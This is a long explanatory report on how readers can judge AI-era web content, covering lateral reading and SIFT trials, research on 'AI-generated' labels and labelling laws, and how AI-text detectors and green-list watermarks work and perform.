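Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it before trusting it. The method comes from a study in which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers, history professors and university students judge unfamiliar websites. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes how the professors and students mostly read down the page and looked at its address, prose and "About" section. The fact-checkers left almost immediately to search for the site in new browser tabs, and they reached more accurate conclusions in less time.

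Suppose an invented site called HeartRoot Daily recommends a herbal powder as a replacement for blood-pressure tablets, in an article by "Dr Elaine Corrow, cardiologist". A reader could check it in three steps:

1. Search for the publisher. The reader looks up the site's name in a new tab and ignores results from the site itself. A company register shows that its owner sells the powder.
2. Search for the author. The official register of doctors has no Elaine Corrow, and no other website mentions her.
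3. Search for the central claim without the site's name. The reader opens a page from a national health service, which warns patients not to stop taking their tablets without seeing a doctor.

The owner's financial interest is a reason to look further, though it doesn't prove the claim wrong. The missing doctor suggests the site is deceiving its readers. The third step answers the medical question, and none of the steps requires knowing whether AI wrote the article.

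Lateral reading can also show that an unimpressive site is trustworthy. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) tested lessons on the method in American high schools. In one of the published lessons, students judge the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a plain design, a .com address and prominent requests for money. A search shows that it is a well-respected charity. The students then examine a post by Joseph Mercola, a physician with more than 280,000 followers at the time, and learn from Wikipedia that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him three times about illegal health claims for his products.

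### Where AI content weakens the method

The third step is the most vulnerable because, as He and Govindan found, search results often include AI-dominant sites. Agreement between pages is good evidence only if the pages are independent. If three pages each have a 20% chance of containing a particular error, the chance that all three contain it is less than 1% if they are independent, but 20% if they all copied the same chatbot answer. One page from a health service is therefore better evidence than several unknown sites that agree.

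The AI summary at the top of a search page may draw on the page the reader is checking, so it isn't independent confirmation. Readers need to open the pages it cites and see whether those pages support the summary. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute Stanford lesson that applies lateral reading to answers from tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity.

Searches for the publisher and author should be more reliable, because a content farm that can easily generate a biography for an invented doctor can't easily add that doctor to an official register. However, finding nothing is weaker evidence against a site than finding something bad, since there may be little information about an honest new site either.

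On social media there may be no useful source to check. Mike Caulfield developed SIFT, a widely taught method whose steps are to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their original context. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he argues that people now get much of their news from influencers who repeat other people's reporting without linking to it. He and his colleagues studied posts on Twitter over three days after the October 2023 attack on Israel. Posts by the seven most-viewed accounts that existed only on Twitter had 1.6 billion views, about 14 times as many as posts by the six most-followed news organisations.

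Caulfield compares investigating such accounts to questioning a postman about the contents of a leaflet. He now suggests starting with the claim. In his draft "SIFT for AI", people put the claim into a chatbot, ask what the evidence is, ask for better sources, and then check outside the chatbot that those sources support the answer. He hasn't yet tested this version. The last step seems essential, since without it people would be relying on the chatbot to check its own answer.

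### Trials in schools and universities

The high-school trial took place in six schools in one district in 2019. Half the schools taught six lessons of about an hour each as part of a government course, and the others taught the usual material. Wineburg and colleagues found that the 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the 228 who didn't. *A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020) gives early results on a 14-point scale: scores rose by about 2.5 points with the lessons and just over half a point without them, a difference of about two points.

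Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that students' scores doubled but reached only half the available points. This doesn't quite match the early results, because a score that doubled by rising 2.5 points would end at about 5 out of 14. Sawchuk also mentions preliminary signs that Black students and those who didn't speak English at home improved less. With only three schools in each group, one unusual school could have affected the result. The team that wrote the lessons also ran the trial, with funding from Google's charitable arm.

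General suspicion probably doesn't explain the improvement, because distrusting everything wouldn't help with some of the tasks. In these, students had to choose the more trustworthy of two sources, such as a well-referenced Wikipedia article and a page on a university website that carried a lobby group's material.

Breakstone and colleagues tested four one-hour online modules in a university nutrition course. The average score of the 87 students rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. In one task, students judged a website that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and had funding from fossil-fuel companies. Only three students looked outside the site before the modules, while 67 did so afterwards. Of those 67, 36 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons, so many students had learned to search but not to interpret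 what they found. The study had no control group, and the instructions reminded students that they could search the web, a reminder they would not get at home.

Larger programmes report improvements too:

- Canada: Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 school students who took a course called CTRL-F. According to CTRL-F's *The Evidence*, students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% afterwards. The study also compared 316 of the students with 287 in other classes with the same teachers.
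- United States: Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation* reports that scores rose by 18% among 3,488 students at Georgia State University after 150 minutes of online modules. This is a comparison of scores before and after the course, so other teaching or practice with the test may explain some of the gain.

The Swedish trial was less encouraging. Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, analysed results from 459 students. Some had attended a fact-checking workshop, and others had played *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation to learn how it works. Each activity took about half an hour, followed by a class discussion. Three months later, neither had significantly improved students' ability to judge true and false news, and workshop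 participants didn't report using verification tools more often.

This study is the closest to a direct comparison of checking and spotting, although it concerned misinformation rather than AI. It neither supports nor refutes the view of the educator Andy Zucker, summarised in Edutopia's *How to Teach Students to Spot What’s Real, Fake—or Deepfake*, that practice at spotting misinformation can be more powerful than training in fact-checking. Nygren and colleagues had fewer than the 1,000 students they had planned for, so they could have missed a modest benefit from either activity. Half an hour may also be too little time. Caulfield says the best SIFT courses he has seen took about seven hours, though he has also seen strong results from two 45-minute sessions.

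Two recent experiments on AI did not teach people to check websites. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared how pupils used a chatbot for science exercises; 76 had attended a short AI-literacy workshop and 40 had not. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested warnings about AI given before people read a misleading AI-generated article.

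The results for the two kinds of teaching aren't directly comparable. Experiments on spotting AI measure how well people separate AI-generated items from human ones, while the source-checking trials mostly grade students' reasons for trusting or rejecting a source. For factual pages, source checking still seems better to teach, because it addresses reliability and doesn't depend on traits of particular AI models' output. However, it takes more time per page and works only if people can find a trustworthy source.

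### Short tips can lower belief in true claims

Posting a few tips on social media is much cheaper than teaching a course. In 2022, researchers tested two sets of tips in an online experiment with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. One set explained how to spot misinformation, and the other explained how to spot political bias. Other participants saw fact-checks or news about misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

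| Tips | Country | Change in belief in false claims | Change in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting misinformation | United States | −0.14 | Not significant |
| Spotting misinformation | Poland | Not significant | Not significant |
| Spotting bias | United States | Not significant | −0.10 |
| Spotting bias | Poland | Not significant | −0.16 |
| Either | Hong Kong | Not significant | Not significant |

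The researchers conclude that most measures against misinformation also make people more sceptical of true information. Of the two sets of tips, only the advice about bias clearly had this effect, and the American result was borderline. Neither set clearly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the United States, all the effects had disappeared a week later.

Even a small loss of belief in true claims can matter, because most news that people see is true. Suppose a reader sees 95 true stories and five false ones, and a tip makes them reject an extra 10% of each. On average, they would reject 9.5 more true stories and 0.5 more false ones. Tips such as "be careful, this could be AI" might have the same effect. Lateral reading can help people confirm true stories as well as reject false ones, but few of the trials measured whether it made people distrust good sites.

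Longer materials may do more. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a randomised trial with 250 American parents in which a short story-based podcast improved critical thinking about health claims and strengthened the parents' intentions to think critically. However, we can't tell from intentions whether they later checked a health website.

### What schools now teach

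Many institutions still teach people to judge a page by looking at it. *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* examined advice on the websites of 50 randomly chosen universities and found that nearly all recommended close reading. Guidance on AI can be just as unhelpful. Wineburg and Ziv criticise Washington state's advice to "critically evaluate" chatbot answers, comparing it to telling learner drivers to be cautious without teaching them to check their blind spots.

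The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission have written a joint AI literacy framework for schools. They published a draft in May 2025 and received comments from more than 2,000 people, according to their project site. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* announced the final version in June 2026, with classroom examples for primary and secondary schools. The framework covers four areas, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Misinformation is a theme throughout, as the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform explains, but the framework covers much more than source checking or spotting AI.

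Researchers have evaluated CTRL-F in Canada and the American lessons by Wineburg's group, which are free for any school to use. No trial seems to have tested whether teaching based on the new framework improves students' judgement of websites.

The framework will also contribute to PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports that these tests will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029. The results could show where students do well, but not which lessons helped them, because countries that teach different lessons also differ in many other ways.

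## Do labels on AI-generated content help readers?

An "AI-generated" label slightly lowers readers' belief in content, whether true or false. It has less effect on what people share and on whether an argument changes their minds. Labelling rules are spreading, but most cover realistic images, sound and video, or apply to AI companies rather than the people who run websites. Much AI-generated web text therefore does not have to carry a visible label.

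### Labels about origin and labels about harm

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process-based labels such as "AI-generated", which describe how content was made, from harm-based labels such as "False", which warn that it may mislead.

Labels can be used to show how content was made or to warn readers that it is misleading, and these two aims can conflict. Suppose a local news site illustrates a true report about a flood with an AI-generated picture, while a Facebook page presents a real photograph of an old flood as today's. An "AI-generated" label would apply only to the news site's picture, so readers who take it as a warning will doubt the true report. A "False" label would go on the Facebook post, but somebody would have to check the claim first, and readers wouldn't learn how the picture was made.

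Wittenberg's team tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Only some of the posts had a label. Participants said how likely they were to share the post and, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
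|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Could mislead people | Second | about −0.21 |
| Generated using AI | Second | about −0.23 |
| Both statements together | Second | −0.34 |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the averages and interactions in the paper. Every label reduced belief modestly. A drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move an average participant to about the 44th percentile of belief among people who saw no label. Combining the two statements reduced belief more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

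The "AI-generated" label made no clear difference to whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI reduced both sharing and liking. The "AI-generated" label may be enough for a platform that only wants to tell people that AI made a post, but a platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake would need a different label.

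Participants also said that the "AI-generated" label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although the label doesn't indicate that. Every post in these experiments was misleading, so readers who took the label as a sign that a post was false judged it more accurately. The same mistake would lead readers to doubt posts that are true.

### True content loses belief too

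Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 headlines to 1,976 Americans. Half of the headlines were true and half were false. ChatGPT wrote half of them, and humans wrote the rest. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "False" label. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated.

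Those two figures combine ratings of accuracy with willingness to share. They also seem to be calculated as percentages of six points, although a scale from 1 to 6 spans only five. Dividing by five gives drops of about 3.2% and 11.2% of the scale. The label lowered accuracy ratings for AI headlines by 0.21 points. Without labels, readers rated the AI versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions of the same stories, so the label cancelled nearly all of that advantage.

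Altay and Gilardi looked for the reason in a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants were told that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. Others were told that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect in either group. It lowered ratings only when people got no explanation (by 0.10 points) or were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything (by 0.08). Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers who see a label without an explanation assume full automation. An "AI-generated" label on an AI-assisted article will therefore mislead many readers about how the publisher produced it.

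*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed 3,861 adults in Britain, drawn at random from postal addresses. This is the best sample, since most label experiments rely on volunteers from online panels. Everyone read an article about universal basic income in the style of the BBC website. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did, or 4.1% of the scale's range. This is close to the equivalent figure of 4.2% for accuracy in the first headline experiment.

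People who had first read a short text about AI's growing use in news reacted less to the British label, so the penalty might shrink as AI writing becomes familiar. Experiments on images don't yet show such a decline. A German experiment from April 2025, described below, found a drop of 0.27 standard deviations for an "AI-generated" label. This was nearly twice the drop in Wittenberg's first experiment, though the participants and questions were different.

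Labels on AI-generated images can also make people doubt true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. When a false claim had an AI-generated image, people judged the claim correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people in the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a d′ of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels (p = 0.046).

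Labels may work better on a real feed than they did in this experiment. Its AI-generated images illustrated true claims as often as false ones, so a label didn't help readers tell whether a claim was true. If most realistic AI images in real news posts accompany false claims, readers who treat the label as a warning will be right more often than not. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI-generated images on fact-checking sites and had to write new captions, but these sites mainly collect falsehoods, so the shortage shows little about how common true posts with AI images are.

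*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from a larger study, in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. The Debrief reports a more alarming result from a smaller experiment with more than 400 people, in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. The larger experiments found that labels lowered belief in false claims, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

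*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI and news, ten of which tested disclosure, and found that disclosure mostly had no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but small studies would often miss a penalty of 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment with 100 people in each group would detect it only about 17% of the time. Results for fiction are also mixed. Sears and Weisberg's readers preferred stories they believed to be human-written, while *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of authorship labels on 254 readers' ratings.

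### Labels and persuasion

Readers can doubt an article's accuracy and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author.

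The arguments moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than those who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have reduced the persuasive effect by less than a fifth. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so disbelief can't explain why the label made so little difference.

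The label's wording may have made the AI messages more persuasive, since real labels don't call the AI an "expert". The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages. But the British experiment used a plain ChatGPT label, which also left support for the policy unchanged, although it lowered perceived accuracy and interest. Gallegos and her colleagues suggest that arguments based on facts tend to persuade people regardless of who wrote them. If so, labels are a weak defence against well-reasoned AI-generated propaganda. They might work better against messages that depend on the reader's trust in a particular person, but neither experiment tested this.

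Older participants found the same message less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one. For video, *From AI labels to trust* similarly reports that labels made AI-generated clips seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on people's intention to share them.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels can also change how people see unlabelled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility, even if people know how the labelling works. Fact-checking researchers call this the implied truth effect. With AI labels, the worry is that people will mistake unlabelled fakes for real photographs.

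In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?* tested how labels affect belief in news images. It showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether each event had really happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 9% of the scale. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 1.9% of the scale.

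Part of that rise is welcome, because it is reasonable to trust real news photographs a little more when fakes carry labels. The rise was clear for the real photographs (2.4%) but not for the unlabelled AI images (1.1%), although the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two. But a real photograph can illustrate a false claim, and Höltervennhoff's participants went wrong in such cases.

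Other experiments have had mixed results on whether the effect exists. The study with 11,044 participants found it, but Altay and Gilardi did not, even though they had told participants in their second experiment that all AI-generated headlines would be labelled. They estimated a rise of 0.8% of the scale, with an interval from −0.8% to 2.2%. That interval includes the German figure of 1.9%, so the two results are compatible.

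*It Works When It Works* offers an explanation for weak results. In its second experiment, the total effect of labelling on unlabelled AI images was close to zero because two influences cancelled out. Labels on some images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but they also reminded people that fakes exist and made them more sceptical in general. Which influence is stronger may depend on how many labels people see and how much they trust the labelling.

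Incomplete labelling can still reduce average belief in AI-generated fakes. If the German figures held at any level of coverage, it would do so as long as labels covered more than about one fake in six. But that average would combine labelled images, made mostly by honest people, with unlabelled ones, made mostly by people who intend to deceive.

For text, a missing label is currently almost no evidence that a person wrote the page, because so few publishers disclose AI use. In the earlier example of 400 pages, suppose 3.5% of the 100 AI pages carry a label, the rate Russell and colleagues found among flagged newspaper articles. An unlabelled page would then have a 24% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 25% for any page. If 90% of the AI pages carried a label, that chance would fall to 3%, and readers could reasonably assume that an unlabelled page was written by a person.

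Many readers don't seem to assume that a person wrote an unlabelled text. When Gallegos's team told participants nothing about a message's author, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

### Why honest publishers lose by disclosing

Disclosure can also reduce trust in the people and organisations that disclose using AI. Schilke and Reimann found this consistently across 13 experiments, according to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). The main reason was that using AI seemed less legitimate. Trust fell less among people who liked AI or were confident in its accuracy.

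AI labels can lower readers' opinion of the creator without reducing their trust in the content. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated news, travel and health texts, and jokes. People had written all of them, but the researchers labelled some as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The labels didn't change ratings of the content's originality, trustworthiness or presentation, but they made participants less satisfied and led them to think the creator was less qualified and less hard-working.

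Publishers who don't disclose that they used AI avoid this penalty and may even gain trust, as AI-assisted writers did in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues. Writers who disclose it give up that possible gain and may lose some trust.

Voluntary labels will mostly appear on the work of publishers who were already fairly careful, because the sites that readers would most like to see labelled have the least incentive to do it. A newspaper could lose subscribers if someone exposes its undisclosed AI articles, whereas a content farm that earns its money from one-time visitors has no lasting relationship with readers to protect.

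More informative labels might reduce the loss of trust that comes from disclosing AI use, but the evidence conflicts. Altay and Gilardi describe an American study by Toff and Simon in which an AI label lowered the perceived trustworthiness of news articles by 3.63 percentage points, and a list of the sources the AI had used greatly reduced the drop. Licenji and Hoxha likewise found scepticism more likely when a disclosure implied full automation and mentioned no human oversight. Yet *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures, covering human oversight and accountability as well as AI use, lowered trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detailed version. Participants also checked sources more often after reading it, which is good for readers but doesn't bring the publisher revenue.

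Some loss of trust may be deserved, given how often Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in AI-generated newspaper articles. Readers are sensible to be more careful when they see a label. But a bare label is unfair to publishers who check their AI text thoroughly, because it doesn't distinguish them from those who don't.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to label AI-generated content could remove the advantage of not disclosing it, if they apply to the right people and are enforced. The main laws differ in who must label content and what they must label.

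| Law | Start | Who has the duty | What it covers | Ordinary website text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who post | Text, images, audio and video | Covered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Companies that offer generative AI | Output of their services, with clearer notice for realistic fakes | No duty on a publisher who only uses the tool |
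| India's amended IT Rules | February 2026 | AI tools and platforms; users of large platforms must declare AI content | Realistic audio, images and video | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Organisations and professionals who publish the content | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest | Rarely covered |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2026, after a delay from January | AI generators with more than a million monthly users | Images, audio and video | Not covered |

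China's rules are the broadest. They require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data, and Pawelczyk's team notes that they penalise people for removing labels or for labelling human-made work as AI-generated. In California, large generators only have to offer users the option of adding a visible label.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the rule most likely to affect European websites, requires publishers to disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text only if the text aims to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, and private individuals who publish for non-professional reasons are also exempt. An AI-generated article about an election would need a label on a site that nobody edits, but not in a newspaper whose editor had checked it. A page of board-game rules would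 probably not need a label in either place.

This exemption makes sense because readers can hold somebody responsible for a checked article. It also means that European readers can't take a missing label as a sign that a human wrote the text, even if every publisher obeys the law. A content farm may claim that an editor reviewed its articles, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

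The EU's voluntary code of practice covers how to mark and label content, and doesn't widen the legal duty. Article 50 separately requires AI companies to add machine-readable marks to their output, including text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to add those marks for existing generators, but it didn't propose delaying the visible labels.

### Labels on social media

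Platforms largely leave labelling to the people who post. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic AI-generated content that could mislead, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Platforms usually label content from their own AI tools automatically, and several also read provenance records attached to files. The researchers found no clear evidence that platforms were using detectors to find other AI-generated content. Someone who makes a fake with another company's tool, removes the provenance record and doesn't disclose that it is AI-generated therefore has a good chance of avoiding a label.

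Automatic labels can wrongly mark real photographs as AI-generated. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after users complained that Meta had applied it to their own photographs. The new wording is less likely to be false, but it gives readers less information about what AI did to the picture.

Readers may not notice the label. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they had missed it at first glance, although they were looking at a single post. Many people in focus groups run by Höltervennhoff's team hadn't noticed labels on platforms that already used them.

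Even so, in the survey that followed the focus groups, 75.7% of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms. Confidence in the labelling was much lower. Of the participants who saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated images, although every AI-generated image they saw had a label.

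## Can detectors, watermarks and provenance records do the job for readers?

The best detectors now recognise fully AI-generated text far more reliably than ordinary readers do, and these detectors almost never flag human writing. They are less reliable on human text that a model has rewritten, and open-source detectors miss text from many of the newest models. Watermarks and provenance records can give good evidence about an image, but readers can rarely use either to check the text of a web page. No published experiment seems to have measured whether people judge web text better when they use a current detector.

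### How detectors work

A trained classifier learns from examples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI texts, so their detector has to learn differences in the writing rather than in the subject. They then look for texts the detector gets wrong and train it on more like them. GPTZero, another commercial detector, also learns from large collections of human and AI text.

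Binoculars, the free detector behind DeGenTWeb, needs no examples of AI text. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because AI text is usually more predictable than human text. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define its score as:

score = log-perplexity under one model / cross-perplexity between two models

To calculate the log-perplexity, a model goes through the text one word or word-piece at a time and assigns a probability to the piece that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a higher value means the text was harder for the model to predict.

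A text's surprise score alone can mislead, because a strange prompt produces surprising text whether a person or a model answers it. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result scored 2.20, well above the average for human text, so a detector using only that score would wrongly label it as human-written.

The cross-perplexity corrects for this. It measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other model at each point in the same text, and an odd subject raises this value too. Dividing by it gave the capybara text a score of 0.73. Binoculars counts anything below about 0.90 as AI-generated, so it classified the text correctly.

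The detector Binoculars can recognise a new model's writing only if that writing is still predictable to the two older models that score it. In 2026, the writing of several leading models stopped being predictable to those two models.

### Accuracy on recent models

In 2025, DeGenTWeb recognised nearly all the test sites made with Wix's AI website builder. Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, and DeGenTWeb then missed all 67 new test sites. He and Govindan report that the median page score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, a score typical of human text. DeGenTWeb also missed every test site made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, although there were only seven sites per model.

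He and Govindan tested Pangram's commercial detector on 660 blog posts from the new Wix sites and 660 pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. However, they estimate that classifying 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

In larger tests, too, Pangram rarely flagged human writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. One of its authors works for Pangram, but the independent tests also found very few false alarms. General-purpose chatbots did about as well when simply asked who wrote a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human text.

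Pangram did much worse on rewritten scientific abstracts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite abstracts published before ChatGPT. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote it out again. Pangram 3.3.2 labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The company has since retired that version.

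| Material | Detector | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 public collections | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| 24 public collections | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |
| New Wix pages and pages from 2014 | Pangram | 660 of 660 | 0 of 660 |
| Rewritten abstracts, easiest model (GPT-5) | Pangram 3.3.2 | 93.5% | 1 of 5,000 |
| Rewritten abstracts, hardest model (Muse-Glimmer) | Pangram 3.3.2 | 20.2% | 1 of 5,000 |

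The rewrites are AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, since the content came from the original authors. Abstracts are also short and follow a strict format. These features probably make detection harder overall, but they can't explain the gap between GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, because both rewrote the same abstracts. Newer models were not consistently harder to detect.

Nakajima and Mizuno's tests of their own detectors suggest that unfamiliar vocabulary is part of the explanation. They set each detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the detector for the previous model had caught more than 99%. Detectors did worse on a model the more its vocabulary differed from that of the model they were trained on (a rank correlation of −0.85). Detectors trained on OpenAI's newest models also missed almost all of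 GPT-4's rewrites, so updating a detector can make it worse at catching text from older models.

Trying to cover every model at once makes detection less accurate. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors together, one for each model, 11.9% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one detector. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A detector's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the names of the models it was tested on.

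People who want to hide their use of AI can often get around detectors, watermarks and provenance records.

### Short texts, edited texts and false accusations

Short texts give a detector less evidence. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4% of AI texts with 256 word-pieces and 20% of those with 128 (roughly 100 words). A product review or a social media comment may be shorter still. Binoculars also did poorly on a collection of texts in languages other than English, catching only about 15% of the AI text, so Visokay and colleagues didn't use it for non-English pages.

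Whether AI-assisted writing counts as AI-generated depends partly on the definition used. One collection used in *Frontier models need only one text* counts a human text as AI prose even when the model changed only about 2% of its words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing is heavier. A writer who used AI to correct spelling could therefore count as an AI user under one definition but not the other.

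Many readers would find it more useful to know who supplied the ideas. In the same paper's test on a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas 97% of the time, averaged over four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. This could help readers distinguish a person's argument polished by a model from one the model invented.

False alarms can harm people even when they are rare. Finding no false alarms in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or up to about 300 wrongly flagged texts per million. Creo and Ranganath cite reports of false accusations against students, some of whom now add typing errors or simplify their writing to avoid suspicion. Early detectors flagged the US Constitution because famous texts appear many times in models' training data, which makes them highly predictable to the models. DeGenTWeb wrongly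 flagged a site hosting the Bible for the same reason.

How people use a detector's labels also affects the number of false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and the detector rarely labelled them "AI". But the false alarm rate was about ten times as high when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted verdicts with lower confidence. A teacher who treats every label except "human" as proof of cheating will accuse many more innocent students than the published error rate suggests.

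The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair to second-language writers is old. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors flagged as AI-written 48% to 76% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, so a detector that relies on predictability can mistake it for AI writing.

These figures don't describe today's best detectors. Pangram flagged only one of the 5,000 human abstracts in the test by Nakajima and Mizuno, and many of their authors probably learned English as a second language. But journal articles are edited, so this result doesn't show how often Pangram would flag a learner's essay. Testing current detectors on unedited essays by learners and native speakers of similar ability would measure that better.

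### How a text watermark works

A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the generator put there deliberately, so it doesn't have to guess from style. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green-list method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Before the model chooses each word or word-piece, a secret key and the preceding text select a random share of the vocabulary, called the green list.
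2. The software slightly raises the scores of the words on that list, making the model more likely to choose them.
3. The list changes at every step, so readers see no obvious preference for particular words.
4. Someone with the key can later rebuild each list and count how many words in the text were green.

A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green words only as often as chance predicts. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test in the following form, where T is the number of words or word-pieces, γ is the green share of the vocabulary and G is the number of green words found:

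z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 words and a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. The text would contain about 50 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If it contains 80, that is 30 more than expected, so z = 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Kirchenbauer's team used a threshold of 4, which human text would exceed about three times in 100,000.

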